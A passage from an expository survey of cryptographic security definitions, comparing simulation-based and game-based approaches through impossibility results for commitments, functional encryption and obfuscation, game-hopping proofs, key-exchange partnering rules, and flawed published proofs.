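| The board keeps all keys hidden until everyone has posted one | No |
| Nothing else at all runs during registration | No |
| The authority takes an active part, as in an earlier scheme by Barak and colleagues | No |

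The hidden board works because the parties can use it to toss coins. If each party posts a random string without seeing the other's, the combined string is random as long as one party is honest, and it can serve as the reference string. Kidron and Lindell consider it highly unrealistic for registration to take place with nothing else running.

The string also has to come from the right distribution. Canetti, Pass and shelat point out in *Cryptography from Sunspots* that the known security proofs fail if the actual distribution differs even slightly from the specified one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to take the string from sunspots or stock prices. Canetti reports that an imperfect string can still suffice if it is unpredictable enough, an efficient process with a short description generates it, and the attacker and simulator know that process.

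If the whole world shares a single reference string, the simulator can no longer generate that string itself, and ideal commitment is again impossible. Canetti describes other setups that avoid this problem. In one, each party has a smart card that signs messages without revealing its key. Another replaces trusted data with limits on message delays and on how far the parties' clocks drift apart.

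Giving the simulator more computing time is an alternative to trusted setup. A simulator that can run for 2ⁿ steps could extract the bit from Naor's scheme by trying every seed, and an efficient dishonest receiver couldn't do the same. Extra time alone wouldn't be enough for that scheme, because a random σ almost never allows two openings, and even an unlimited simulator can't find a second opening that doesn't exist. The protocol has to contain a second opening that can be found, but only slowly. A framework that Prabhakaran and Sahai proposed in 2004 gives attackers and simulators this extra computing power, and Datta and colleagues note that it allows a commitment functionality.

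Allowing a slow simulator weakens the guarantee. It means only that whatever an efficient attacker achieves against the protocol, a much more powerful attacker could achieve against the ideal system. Suppose the same network hosts a contest with a prize for solving a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ steps. An ordinary simulation proof shows that adding the commitment protocol won't help anyone win, but a proof with a slow simulator doesn't, because the simulator could solve the puzzle by itself. Canetti, Lin and Pass were concerned with such side effects on other protocols when they proposed a notion of security that allows practically any functionality to be realised without setup. Canetti argues that any relaxation that works without setup must either give up general composition or be too weak to guarantee even the usual security of a protocol running alone.

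*Composable Long-Term Security with Rewinding* (2023) describes a framework that lets simulators rewind in a limited way while supporting universal composition. Its commitment scheme still uses a common reference string.

### Restricting the guarantee

Other remedies leave the simulator as it is and weaken the security guarantee. *Conditional Reactive Simulatability* (Backes, Dürmuth and colleagues, 2010) deals with protocols that are secure except when their surroundings behave in particular ways. It requires a simulation only for environments that meet a stated condition. For the encryption functionality, for instance, the condition might be that nobody reveals a key after using it, so that the simulator never has to explain an old ciphertext. Anyone who uses the protocol must prove that the rest of the system meets the condition.

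Jost and Maurer's *Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees* addresses the case where an attacker takes over a party partway through a run and the simulator has to explain messages it has already sent. The paper's guarantees hold only during stated intervals, so the definition no longer requires one simulation that covers the whole run.

A designer can also go back to the hiding and binding games, which need neither setup nor a simulator, but a commitment scheme that passes both games can still fail in a larger system. Suppose Alice and Carol each commit to a bit using Naor's scheme, and Carol wins if the bits differ. Alice sends Carol a string σ for Carol's commitment, and Carol sends the same σ back for Alice's. Alice commits by sending y, and Carol replies with y ⊕ σ. If Alice then opens her commitment as b with seed r, Carol can open hers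 as the opposite bit with the same r. Carol wins every time, though she never learns Alice's bit early and never changes her own commitment.

With the ideal functionality, Carol would have to name a bit without knowing Alice's, so she would win only half the time. A further game-based definition, non-malleability, rules out this kind of copying. Canetti and Fischlin point out that its standard form covers only instances of a single protocol. They say it is easy to construct two commitment protocols that each meet the definition but let a receiver in one commit to a related value in the other.

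### Is the protocol or the definition to blame?

Carol's trick shows that the simulation-based definition rejects Naor's scheme for a good reason. A less demanding definition would not avoid the impossibility results if it still guaranteed security in every larger system. Lindell (2003) showed in *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation* that a protocol that remains secure, in the simulation-based sense, when it runs alongside arbitrary other protocols must already satisfy a version of universal composability that differs only in the order of the quantifiers. The impossibility results carry over to that version, as Lindell notes, and he concluded that universal composability is not overly restrictive.

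The result is therefore a reason not to use an ordinary two-party protocol as an ideal commitment in systems that nobody has analysed. The protocol's proofs of hiding and binding remain valid. Datta and colleagues suggest that developing conditional guarantees may be more productive than continuing to adjust the general definition. If a designer controls the whole system and can show that every use of the commitment reduces to the hiding and binding games, trusted setup is unnecessary and would add a new party to trust.

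## Why do simulation definitions fail for functional encryption and program obfuscation?

The simulator for a commitment has to send a message before it receives the committed bit, and a trapdoor in a reference string lets it open that message as either 0 or 1. In functional encryption, the simulator may have to make one short object consistent with thousands of bits. If there are more possible lists of bits than possible objects, some lists have no matching object, even with a trapdoor.

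Suppose an attacker holds 20,000 restricted keys, each of which reveals one bit about a message, and then receives a ciphertext of 10,000 bits. In the ideal system, the simulator makes both the keys and the ciphertext. It has to issue the keys before it receives the answers they should give, and then find a ciphertext that decrypts to those 20,000 bits. With the keys fixed, each ciphertext decrypts to one list of answers, so the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ciphertexts produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. The simulator can therefore match at most one list in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

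A real sender doesn't have this problem, because the message determines all the answers. If messages are 256 bits long, at most 2²⁵⁶ lists can occur, and a ciphertext is long enough to identify one. But the simulator receives only the answers. If they look random to every efficient program, the simulator can't do noticeably better on them than on a truly random list. Otherwise, an efficient program could tell the answers from random bits by running the simulator and checking whether its ciphertext decrypts correctly.

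### Many messages, then one short key

Boneh and colleagues used a count of this kind against their own simulation-based definition, with the key as the short object. Their proof concerns identity-based encryption, one of the simplest kinds of functional encryption. Say that keys are at most 1,000 bits long and the security parameter is 128. The attacker asks for encryptions of 1,128 random bits, all addressed to the identity "0", and then does the following:

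1. It hashes the public parameters and all the ciphertexts together to get a string w.
2. It requests the key for the identity w, which opens none of the ciphertexts.
3. It requests the key for "0" and decrypts everything.

The string w acts as a timestamp because it can be computed only after the ciphertexts are fixed. The definition compares the order of key requests in the real and ideal systems, so the simulator must also request w first. It therefore has to fix the ciphertexts before it has any information about the 1,128 bits. When it receives the bits, it must produce a key that decrypts those ciphertexts to exactly those bits. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys and 2¹¹²⁸ possible lists of bits, so a suitable key exists for only about one list in 2¹²⁸.

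This rules out simulation security for identity-based encryption if the attacker can obtain unlimited ciphertexts before it requests keys. The result holds even if the simulator can be designed for one particular attacker, and even if the hash function is a random oracle, provided the simulator can't choose the oracle's answers. It doesn't apply to a system that encrypts fewer bits in total than a key contains.

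The attacker in this proof learns nothing it shouldn't, since anyone with the key for "0" is allowed to read all 1,128 bits. The proof shows that no simulator exists, but it does not show that every scheme leaks.

The simulator can succeed if it can choose the oracle's answers. Boneh and colleagues change the scheme so that the sender encrypts a random string r and attaches H(r) ⊕ m, where H is the oracle and m is the message. The simulator attaches a random string R instead. Once the attacker obtains a key that opens the ciphertext, the simulator learns m and sets H(r) to R ⊕ m. The attacker is very unlikely to have asked for H(r) earlier, because r was encrypted. The 1,128 bits no longer have to fit into the key, because the simulator supplies each one through a separate answer from H.

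### Many keys, then one short ciphertext

Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues (2013) reversed the counting argument in *Functional Encryption: New Perspectives and Lower Bounds*, so that the ciphertext is too short. Their example uses a weak pseudorandom function, which has a secret seed and gives outputs that look random at randomly chosen points. The message is a seed s, each key belongs to a point x, and decryption reveals the function's output at x. The attacker collects keys for any number of random points and then asks for a single ciphertext, as in the example with 20,000 keys.

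If weak pseudorandom functions exist, no scheme for this function, or for all efficient functions, can be simulation-secure against an attacker who may hold any number of keys before receiving one ciphertext. This result does not apply to identity-based encryption, because if the attacker already has a key that opens the ciphertext, the simulator learns the whole message and encrypts it.

De Caro, Iovino and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the Achievability of Simulation-Based Security for Functional Encryption* that the impossibility result still holds if the simulator can inspect the attacker's code. They proved a similar result for attackers who must choose all their messages and keys at once, with no limit on the number of either. They also showed that a single key is enough to make simulation impossible if its output is longer than the ciphertext and the simulator can't inspect the attacker's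 code.

A random oracle seemed to offer a way out, because the simulator could send the missing bits in the oracle's answers, as it does for identity-based encryption. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters (2018), in *Impossibility of Simulation Secure Functional Encryption Even with Random Oracles*, ruled this out with an attacker that stops using the oracle partway through:

1. The attacker collects keys for many random points.
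2. It encrypts random seeds of its own and decrypts them with every key, recording each oracle query and answer. The simulator can't hide anything useful in these answers, because the attacker hasn't chosen its challenge message yet.
3. It submits a new random seed and receives the ciphertext.
4. It decrypts this ciphertext with a small share of its keys, still using the oracle and recording the answers.
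5. It decrypts the ciphertext with the remaining keys but without the oracle. It looks up each query in its record and makes up a random answer if the query isn't there. It outputs 1 if at least seven eighths of the results are correct.

In the real system, the record contains most of the queries that decryption needs, so the attacker outputs 1 with probability at least 3/4 minus a negligible amount. The test tolerates errors because some decryptions fail when a rare query is missing from the record.

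In the ideal system, the simulator learns the correct results only after step 3. It can then send information only through the ciphertext and the oracle's answers in step 4. Suppose these amount to 10,000 bits. The attacker sets aside 16 times as many keys, 160,000, for step 5. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ things the simulator could send leads to one list of results, and about 2⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ lists agree with it in at least seven eighths of the positions. Together they cover at most about 2⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists, so the attacker almost never outputs 1. (With only 20,000 keys, the tolerance for errors would spoil the count, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of nearly correct lists could cover everything.)

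This is consistent with Boneh and colleagues' positive result, which covers only schemes where anyone can read the access label and a key opens either the whole message or nothing. All the keys that open such a ciphertext reveal the same message, so one hash answer of the same length as the message can supply it. To read each new ciphertext, the attacker must query the oracle for a new hash answer, even in the real system. With the pseudorandom function, each key reveals another bit about the same message. The information one ciphertext must convey therefore grows with the number of keys, while the ciphertext and the answers in step 4 stay the same size.

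The result also refuted a 2013 claim by De Caro and colleagues that a random oracle could turn any game-secure scheme for all circuits into one that is simulation-secure for unlimited messages and keys. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters pointed out the conflict. De Caro and colleagues, who had already noticed a problem, changed the theorem to start from schemes whose functions can query the oracle, but Agrawal, Koppula and Waters showed that such schemes can't exist.

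### Programs as black boxes

An obfuscator turns a program into another that does the same thing but is hard to understand. A company could use one to sell software without revealing how it works. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) studied the natural simulation-based definition. It requires the obfuscated program to be a virtual black box, meaning that anything someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute by running the original program on inputs of their choice.

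Formally, an obfuscator O meets the definition if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program C,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S, with black-box access to C, outputs 1]|

is negligible in the size of C. The attacker reads the obfuscated code. The simulator can only submit inputs to C and see the outputs, though it also knows the size of C.

The definition limits the attacker to a one-bit output because an attacker that could output anything could output the obfuscated program itself. The simulator would then have to write a program that agrees with C everywhere after seeing C's output on only a limited number of inputs. This is infeasible for a pseudorandom function with 128-bit inputs, for much the same reason as with the short ciphertext.

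Restricting the output to one bit removes this problem, but Barak and colleagues found a counterexample even so. Choose two secret random strings α and β, each k bits long, and consider two programs:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and k zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who holds obfuscated versions of both programs can run D on C and get 1. If the attacker instead has a program Z that outputs zeros on every input in place of C, running D on Z gives 0, unless β is all zeros. The attacker can therefore distinguish the two cases almost perfectly without learning α or β.

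A simulator with black-box access can distinguish C from Z only by submitting α. If k is 128 and the simulator makes a billion queries, its chance of submitting α is about 2⁻⁹⁸. Access to D doesn't help, because the simulator would have to submit a program that outputs β on α without having either string. The simulator therefore behaves almost identically in the two cases and can't match the attacker in both. This holds for any obfuscator, because another program can still run the obfuscated code.

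Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program that can't be obfuscated, with an extra input bit to select between them. The attacker separates the two halves and feeds the obfuscated C to D. This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. But a circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed length, so the obfuscated C may be too long for D to read.

For circuits, D therefore gives out the bits of α in encrypted form, performs logical operations on encrypted bits, and reveals α to anyone who submits an encryption of β. The attacker uses D to evaluate the obfuscated C on the encrypted α one gate at a time, then submits the resulting encryption of β. The simulator can't do this because black-box access to C doesn't reveal its gates. The construction needs one-way functions, but an efficient obfuscator would imply that they exist, so no efficient obfuscator can meet the definition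 for all circuits.

The result extends to obfuscators with unlimited running time, if one-way functions exist, and to obfuscators that occasionally make mistakes. In a stronger version, the attacker recovers the program's entire source code, while somebody with black-box access can't tell a certain part of it from random bits. This failure is a real security problem for these programs because the attacker obtains secrets that the ideal system would protect, whereas the attackers on functional encryption learned only what their keys allowed.

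Barak and colleagues also built encryption and signature schemes that meet the usual security definitions, but anyone given any program that encrypts or signs with the secret key can extract the key from it. Designers therefore can't safely turn an arbitrary shared-key scheme into a public-key one by publishing an obfuscated encryption program, an idea Diffie and Hellman had suggested in the 1970s. But the counterexamples are contrived, and they don't rule out virtual black-box obfuscation for a particular class of useful programs.

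### A weaker definition that can be met

Barak and colleagues also suggested indistinguishability obfuscation, whose definition doesn't use a simulator. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, an attacker shouldn't be able to tell whether the original circuit computed (x + 1)² or x² + 2x + 1. The counterexample doesn't rule out this definition, because C and Z give different outputs on α and the definition only covers circuits that agree on every input.

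The requirement of equal outputs resembles the rule in the functional encryption game that bars messages with different permitted outputs, and it has a similar drawback. A secret constant in a program is guaranteed to stay hidden only if some program of the same size computes the same function without revealing the constant. Otherwise, an obfuscator can meet the definition and still reveal it.

Even so, the definition proved very useful. By 2020 more than a hundred papers had used it to build other cryptographic tools, according to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. What was missing was a convincing construction. Every earlier one relied on a hardness assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptographers had broken several of these. Jain and colleagues replaced them with four assumptions that already had other uses:

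- The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds in two groups linked by a pairing, an efficient map that combines an element from each.
- Linear equations with a small random error in every equation look random.
- Linear equations also look random if only a few contain errors, but those errors can be of any size.
- Some pseudorandom generator stretches n bits to n¹⁺ᵗ bits, for some t above zero, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

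Earlier work had shown that most of these assumptions, together with a special pseudorandom generator, were enough. Part of that generator's seed is public, and its output must be a degree-two polynomial in the private part. Jain and colleagues built it by hiding an ordinary generator's seed with noisy linear equations. Because errors are rare, a short correction in the private part of the seed can repair their effect on the output.

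The theorem requires all four problems to be hard even for attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than a full exponential. If the problems are assumed to be hard only for polynomial-time attackers, as is usual, they still give functional encryption for all efficient functions, secure against any number of key-holders who pool their keys. This security has to be game-based, because Agrawal, Gorbunov and colleagues had already ruled out simulation-based security for such schemes.

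### Keeping the simulator for functional encryption

The number of answers is not an obstacle if the ciphertext is long enough to hold them all. In *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation* (2012), Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee built functional encryption for efficiently computable functions, assuming a preset limit on how many keys an attacker can collect. Their construction needs only ordinary public-key encryption and a simple kind of pseudorandom generator.

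De Caro and colleagues showed exactly where a limit is needed. Their compiler, which needs no random oracle, starts from a scheme for all circuits that passes the game and adds hidden slots to its messages and keys. An honest sender sets a flag to 0, and decryption then works as usual. The simulator sets the flag to 1, and decryption outputs an answer from one of two places:

- For a key issued before the ciphertext, the answer comes from a table inside the ciphertext.
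- For a key issued afterwards, the answer comes from the key itself, where the simulator has stored it in encrypted form.

The outputs are the same under either flag setting, so game-based security guarantees that an attacker can't tell the settings apart, and therefore can't tell the simulation from the real system. The table has a fixed size, which limits the number of earlier keys. Each later key must store one answer per ciphertext, so the number of ciphertexts must also be limited. The number of later keys can be unlimited because each has its own storage.

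With a random oracle, Agrawal, Koppula and Waters could allow unlimited messages as long as the number of keys has a limit. They also proved that unlimited messages followed by unlimited keys remain impossible. The main results are:

| What the attacker may request | Functions covered | No random oracle | Random oracle with answers chosen by the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited messages, then keys | Identity-based encryption | Impossible | Possible |
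| Unlimited keys, then one message | All efficient functions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unlimited messages, then unlimited keys | All efficient functions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unlimited messages, limited keys | All efficient functions | Impossible | Possible |
| Limited messages and earlier keys, unlimited later keys | All efficient functions | Possible | Possible |

The possible cases depend on hardness assumptions, and the last also needs a scheme that passes the game.

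A simulator that can rewind the attacker avoids some of these limits. In *On the Power of Rewinding Simulators in Functional Encryption*, De Caro and Iovino let the simulator give the attacker a trial ciphertext and see which keys the attacker requests. The simulator receives the answers for those keys, rewinds the attacker, and uses the answers to make a better ciphertext. For identity-based encryption, if the attacker requests the key for "0" in a trial run, the simulator learns the messages and can then encrypt them properly.

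The simulator may receive answers only for keys that the attacker would request in some run. Otherwise, it could learn the whole message and make an insecure scheme look secure. De Caro and Iovino proved, without a random oracle, that this definition is equivalent to the game-based one for schemes with a readable access label. But for general functions, an attacker can force the simulator to keep rewinding, and a simulation with negligible error is impossible. Their positive results accept a larger error, which can be made smaller than the inverse of any chosen polynomial. Universal composability also doesn't allow rewinding.

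### Keys that leak partway through

The same counting argument applies to ordinary encryption when an attacker can steal keys during the attack. As with secure channels, the simulator may have to produce a ciphertext before it knows the message, then present a key that decrypts the ciphertext to that message. With 256-bit keys, a fixed ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2²⁵⁶ different messages, far too few to cover every possible million-bit file. Cryptographers call this the commitment problem. Non-committing encryption solves it, but its keys must be at least as long as the messages.

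*Handling Adaptive Compromise for Practical Encryption Schemes* (Jaeger and Tyagi, 2020) describes how this affects working systems such as BurnBox, which protects travellers whose devices may be searched at a border. BurnBox encrypts each file under a separate key and stores the ciphertexts in the cloud. Before a search, the user deletes the keys to sensitive files, and the authority gets the rest. The security definition lets the attacker influence which files the user hides, so the simulator has to produce all the ciphertexts before it knows which ones it must later explain.

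One common response is to make the attacker choose all its requests in advance. Jaeger and Tyagi consider this too weak, because it is easy to construct schemes that are secure against such attackers but reveal their keys to attackers that adapt their requests. Another response is to treat the encryption scheme as ideal. BurnBox does this, but its implementation uses AES-GCM, which doesn't behave like the ideal scheme, so the proof is only heuristic evidence that the implementation is secure.

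Jaeger and Tyagi keep the simulator and idealise a smaller component, the pseudorandom function inside the encryption scheme. In a simple case, the scheme encrypts a message m by choosing a random string r and sending r with H(K, r) ⊕ m, where K is the key and H is a random oracle. The simulator sends random strings as the ciphertext. If the attacker later steals the key, the simulator picks K and sets H(K, r) so that the ciphertext decrypts to m.

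Others had used this trick, but they had to repeat the argument for every combination of application, pseudorandom function and method of encrypting long messages. Jaeger and Tyagi define security under key theft separately at each level, so each application, function and encryption method needs only one proof. With ten applications, three functions and four encryption methods, the number of proofs drops from 120 to 17. Only the three proofs about the functions involve choosing an oracle's answers. This matters because such arguments are easy to get wrong. Jaeger and Tyagi examined fifteen papers on searchable encryption and similar systems. Few gave the details of this argument, and every proof that did contained an error.

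Jost and Maurer avoid the oracle by asking for less. They note that cryptographers commonly regard the commitment problem as an artefact of the definitions, since the stolen key would let the attacker read the message anyway. Their interval-wise guarantees need no single simulation of the whole run, so they can change whenever a key leaks. For a channel with separate keys for encryption and authentication, they get three guarantees:

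- Until either key leaks, the channel is secure.
- If the encryption key leaks first, messages remain authentic until the authentication key leaks too.
- After the encryption key leaks, honest messages still decrypt correctly.

For this channel, any standard semantically secure encryption scheme combined with ordinary message authentication is enough. A simulator with unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problem in general. For example, if the seed of a pseudorandom generator may leak later, almost no random string has a seed that produces it.

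Hofheinz, Matt and Maurer argued in 2015 that the standard game for identity-based encryption was the wrong definition, because a scheme that satisfied it still didn't achieve the expected simulation-based guarantee. Jost and Maurer later used interval-wise guarantees to write an ideal specification that corresponds exactly to that game. This supports the view that, for identity-based encryption, the problem was requiring one consistent simulation of the whole run.

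## What does each style cost to write and to prove?

A designer who settles for a game-based definition avoids many of these impossibility results and usually gets a shorter proof. The advantage is clearest for small components such as encryption schemes. For larger tasks such as key exchange, some of the effort saved on the proof goes into writing the definition, which needs rules about which attacks don't count.

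### A proof as a sequence of games

Shoup describes a way to split a security proof into steps small enough to check one at a time. Game 0 is the game in the definition, with some fixed attacker. The prover changes it slightly to get Game 1, changes that to get Game 2, and continues until the attacker's probability of winning is obvious. If the number of steps is constant and each changes this probability only negligibly, the probability in Game 0 is negligibly close to the probability in the last game.

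Shoup finds that three kinds of step are enough in practice:

- The prover replaces one random value with another that no efficient program can tell from it. The check is to write a program that receives a value of either kind and runs the rest of the game around it.
- The prover changes what happens only if some rare event F occurs. The attacker's probability of winning then changes by at most Pr[F], because the two games are identical whenever F doesn't occur. Shoup calls this the Difference Lemma.
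- The prover describes the same game in a different way, to prepare for the next step. The probability doesn't change at all.

As an example of a rare event, suppose the challenger picks a random 128-bit number for each of 2³² messages, and the next game forbids repeats. There are about 2⁶³ pairs of numbers, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so this step changes the adversary's chance of winning by at most about 2⁻⁶⁵.

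The proof for ElGamal encryption has a single step, which replaces gˣʸ with gᶻ. Hashed ElGamal, a variant that encrypts bit strings instead of group elements, needs two steps. Its public key consists of gˣ and a key k for a hash function H, and the sender encrypts m as (gʸ, H_k(gˣʸ) ⊕ m). Besides decisional Diffie–Hellman, the proof assumes that H is entropy smoothing, which means that even given k, no efficient program can distinguish the hash of a random group element from a random string.

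| Game | Second part of the ciphertext | What the prover must check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H_k(gˣʸ) ⊕ m_b | This is exactly the IND-CPA game for the scheme |
| 1 | H_k(gᶻ) ⊕ m_b | A program given gˣ, gʸ and either gˣʸ or gᶻ can run the whole game without knowing x or y |
| 2 | random string ⊕ m_b | A program given k and either a hash or a random string can run the whole game, which uses gᶻ nowhere else |

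In Game 2 the attacker guesses b correctly with probability exactly 1/2. To show this, the prover has to check that the random string is independent of everything else the attacker sees, including the two messages the attacker chose earlier. Since the attacker has no advantage in Game 2, its advantage in Game 0 is at most the sum of the changes in advantage over the two steps. If each change is at most 2⁻⁸⁰, the total is at most 2⁻⁷⁹.

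The prover has to replace gˣʸ with gᶻ before replacing the hash, because entropy smoothing applies only to a random group element that the attacker has no other information about. gˣʸ doesn't qualify, since the attacker sees gˣ and gʸ, which together determine it.

Shoup warns that the method only organises a proof. It doesn't supply the ideas, and it doesn't suit every proof. Small slips are also easy to make: Shoup's own proof for plain ElGamal has only Games 0 and 1, but at one point it refers to Game 2. (The slip is harmless.)

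### The same scheme with a simulator

Suppose a receiver publishes a hashed ElGamal key and a sender uses it to encrypt one message of fixed length, over a channel where the attacker can read messages but not alter them. Proving this exchange secure by simulation involves three tasks.

A simulation-based definition first requires writing the ideal functionality. For a single message m, the functionality takes m from the sender, reveals to the attacker that a message exists, and gives m to the receiver. This is easy to write, but Canetti needed five attempts to write the functionality for signatures.

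Next, the prover needs a simulator for each set of parties that the attacker might control:

| Parties the attacker controls | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Neither | Generates a key pair, and sends gʸ and a random string as the ciphertext |
| Sender | Generates a key pair, decrypts the attacker's ciphertext and gives the result to the functionality |
| Receiver | Gets m from the functionality, since the receiver may read it, and encrypts it honestly under the attacker's key |
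| Both | Just runs the attacker, since there is no honest party to imitate |

Finally, the prover has to show that no environment can tell the real system from the ideal one. If the attacker controls neither party, the proof repeats the move from Game 0 to Game 2, with the environment choosing the message. In the other three cases, the simulator does exactly what the honest party would do, so the proof needs no hardness assumption. The proof uses no more games than before, and the additional work is in defining the functionality and handling those three cases.

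The work grows quickly if the attacker can take over parties partway through, because the commitment problem then arises for the simulator. The prover has to change the scheme, weaken the functionality or idealise the hash function. More parties also add cases, and with ten parties the attacker might control any of 1,024 sets, although one description of a simulator usually covers many of them.

In a discussion on Stack Exchange, a cryptographer who has written a tutorial on simulation proofs prefers simulation in most cases, partly because its composition theorems simplify later proofs. Another contributor finds simulation proofs less intuitive and harder to understand. A third notes that many simulation proofs are sequences of games.

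### Rules against trivial wins

A simulation-based definition seldom needs a list of forbidden attacks. If the attacker controls the receiver, it can read the message in the ideal system too, so reading it in the real system doesn't count against the scheme. The designer of a game-based definition has to find such cases and exclude them explicitly.

Without restrictions, the attacker in the key-exchange game could always win by asking for the key of the session it tests. Rogaway therefore requires the tested session to be fresh. A session between Alice and Bob stops being fresh if the attacker takes over either of them, or asks for the key of that session or its partner. Two sessions are partners if they meet all of these conditions:

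- Both have accepted a key, and they share a session identifier that no other session has.
- One of them started the exchange and the other responded.
- Alice's session names Bob as the other party, and Bob's names Alice.

A definition that pairs too many sessions forbids real attacks, so weak protocols can pass, while one that pairs too few lets the attacker win without doing any harm. In *No-Match Attacks and Robust Partnering Definitions*, Li and Schäge (2017) exploited the second problem in definitions that pair sessions by comparing their messages. Suppose Bob's program ignores the last bit of Alice's message. If the attacker flips that bit in transit, Alice and Bob compute the same key but have different records of the conversation. Their sessions no longer count as partners, so the attacker can test Alice's session, ask for the key of Bob's session, and compare the two.

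Li and Schäge's attacks invalidated some proofs, and they suspected that many more were flawed or incomplete. They proposed pairing two sessions if they would have computed the same key had the attacker only listened. Brzuska and colleagues prefer to pair sessions that actually hold the same key, and they let the attacker ask whether two sessions do. They proved that if a protocol is secure under at least one other pairing rule that meets certain soundness conditions, it is also secure under theirs.

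The definition must also specify what happens when an attacker breaks the rules. It can exclude such attackers, let them play and count the game as lost, or refuse to answer the forbidden request. The choice can change the definition, even for basic encryption. *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (Rogaway and Zhang, 2018) recounts that Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz identified four versions of IND-CCA that researchers hadn't always kept apart. The versions differ in how they penalise an attacker for asking to decrypt the challenge ciphertext, and in whether the ban also covers requests made before the attacker receives that ciphertext. Only two of the four versions are equivalent to each other.

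Rogaway and Zhang derive the rules from the requirement that the scheme work correctly. For public-key encryption, they start with two games that are easy to tell apart. In the real game, the attacker can have messages encrypted and ciphertexts decrypted. The ideal game is the same except that it encrypts zeros instead of the attacker's messages. An attacker who asks for an encryption of "buy" and then has the result decrypted gets "buy" in the real game and zeros in the ideal one.

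Their remedy is oracle silencing, in which both games stop answering for good once the attacker makes a request that has only one possible answer under correctness. Every correct scheme must decrypt that ciphertext to "buy", so the attacker already knows what the real game would answer, and requesting the decryption silences both games. If the attacker changes a bit of the ciphertext first, correctness no longer determines the answer, so the request is allowed. The resulting definition is equivalent to the usual IND-CCA. It also gives a reason to prefer the two equivalent versions, because the other two also discard wins that correctness doesn't make inevitable.

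The method saves more work for encrypted streams, where some receivers tolerate lost or reordered messages and others don't. Boyd and three colleagues had published four definitions for such streams and adjusted one about a year later. With silencing, the designer only specifies which delivery orders a correct receiver must accept, and the same two games produce the matching definition.

Silencing works only if the attacker can predict it. Rogaway and Zhang describe a game that reveals π(x₀) and π(x₁) for a one-way permutation π. On the next request, it returns a hard-to-compute bit of either x₀ or x₁, chosen at random. If the two bits are equal, only one answer is possible, so the game goes silent. The attacker then learns that the bits are equal, which it couldn't have computed. The game for functional encryption failed for the same reason, because it treated an attacker who had π(x) as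 already knowing x, even though the attacker couldn't compute x from π(x). Silencing also assumes perfect correctness, so it doesn't cover schemes that occasionally fail to decrypt.

Disagreements about trivial wins continue. In January 2026, Tessaro told a workshop at the US standards institute NIST that inconsistent definitions make threshold signature schemes impossible to compare (*Defining Unforgeability for Threshold Signatures*, 2026). An attacker should be able to produce only the signatures it could trivially obtain, but definitions can differ over what "trivially" means. Suppose a signature needs three signers, but an attacker who controls one of them produces a valid signature after persuading only one honest signer to take part. Under a lenient definition, this signature counts as trivial because an honest signer approved the message, while under a stricter one it counts as a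 forgery because only two signers took part.

### Complexity and published errors

In 2004 Rogaway thought cryptography was in a sort of "crisis of complexity". As goals became more ambitious, he no longer found what people called definitions and proofs rigorous or convincing. He hoped that general simulation frameworks, such as Canetti's and one by Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, would help by letting people build large proofs from smaller ones. But he found the frameworks themselves long and complex, and in places still imprecise and hard to understand. He also doubted the common assumption that the definitions they produced were always stricter than direct ones.

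In later work, composition theorems let designers split large proofs, but published functionalities for signatures and key exchange needed correction, and Jaeger and Tyagi found errors in simulation proofs for searchable encryption and similar systems.

Game-based proofs have a long record of errors too. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) lists ten major flawed proofs, seven of them from the field's leading conferences, Crypto and Eurocrypt. The error in the proof for OAEP, a padding method for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. XLS, a method for extending a cipher to longer messages, turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it. The paper also lists 35 other types of protocol with flawed proofs.

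Nine of the ten major examples of flawed proofs concern game-based properties. The exception is a 2008 proof that used a simulator to argue that six rounds of a standard construction are enough to build an ideal block cipher from a random oracle. The researchers who found the error gave a new proof for 14 rounds. The list doesn't show which style is more prone to error, because it doesn't include the number of correct proofs in each.

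Koblitz and Menezes put much of the blame on how cryptographers publish. Authors rush to meet conference deadlines and usually put their proofs in appendices, which reviewers aren't expected to read. The field's main preprint archive received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018.

A proof can also be about the wrong protocol. In 2009 Lindell proved the security of a Bluetooth pairing mode in which two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and the owner compares six-digit numbers on their screens. Lindell's version computed those numbers from the whole points, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018 Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could set both y-coordinates to zero without changing the numbers. There was then a 25% chance that both devices ended up with the key 0. A simulation-based proof of the same simplified protocol would not have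 revealed the attack either.

### Are the proofs or the definitions at fault?

The dispute over such failures began before most of these examples were found. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich (2006) replied to the version already online in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He argued that the important change since the early 1980s was in what cryptographers prove. They now define security first, typically by comparison with an ideal system, and then look for a scheme that meets the definition.

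Goldreich gives the example of defining encryption as secure if finding the secret key is infeasible. A scheme that ignores its key and sends every message unchanged meets this definition. A proof of this would be correct, but the definition would be flawed. He sees mistakes in proofs as a reason to apply rigorous methods more carefully.

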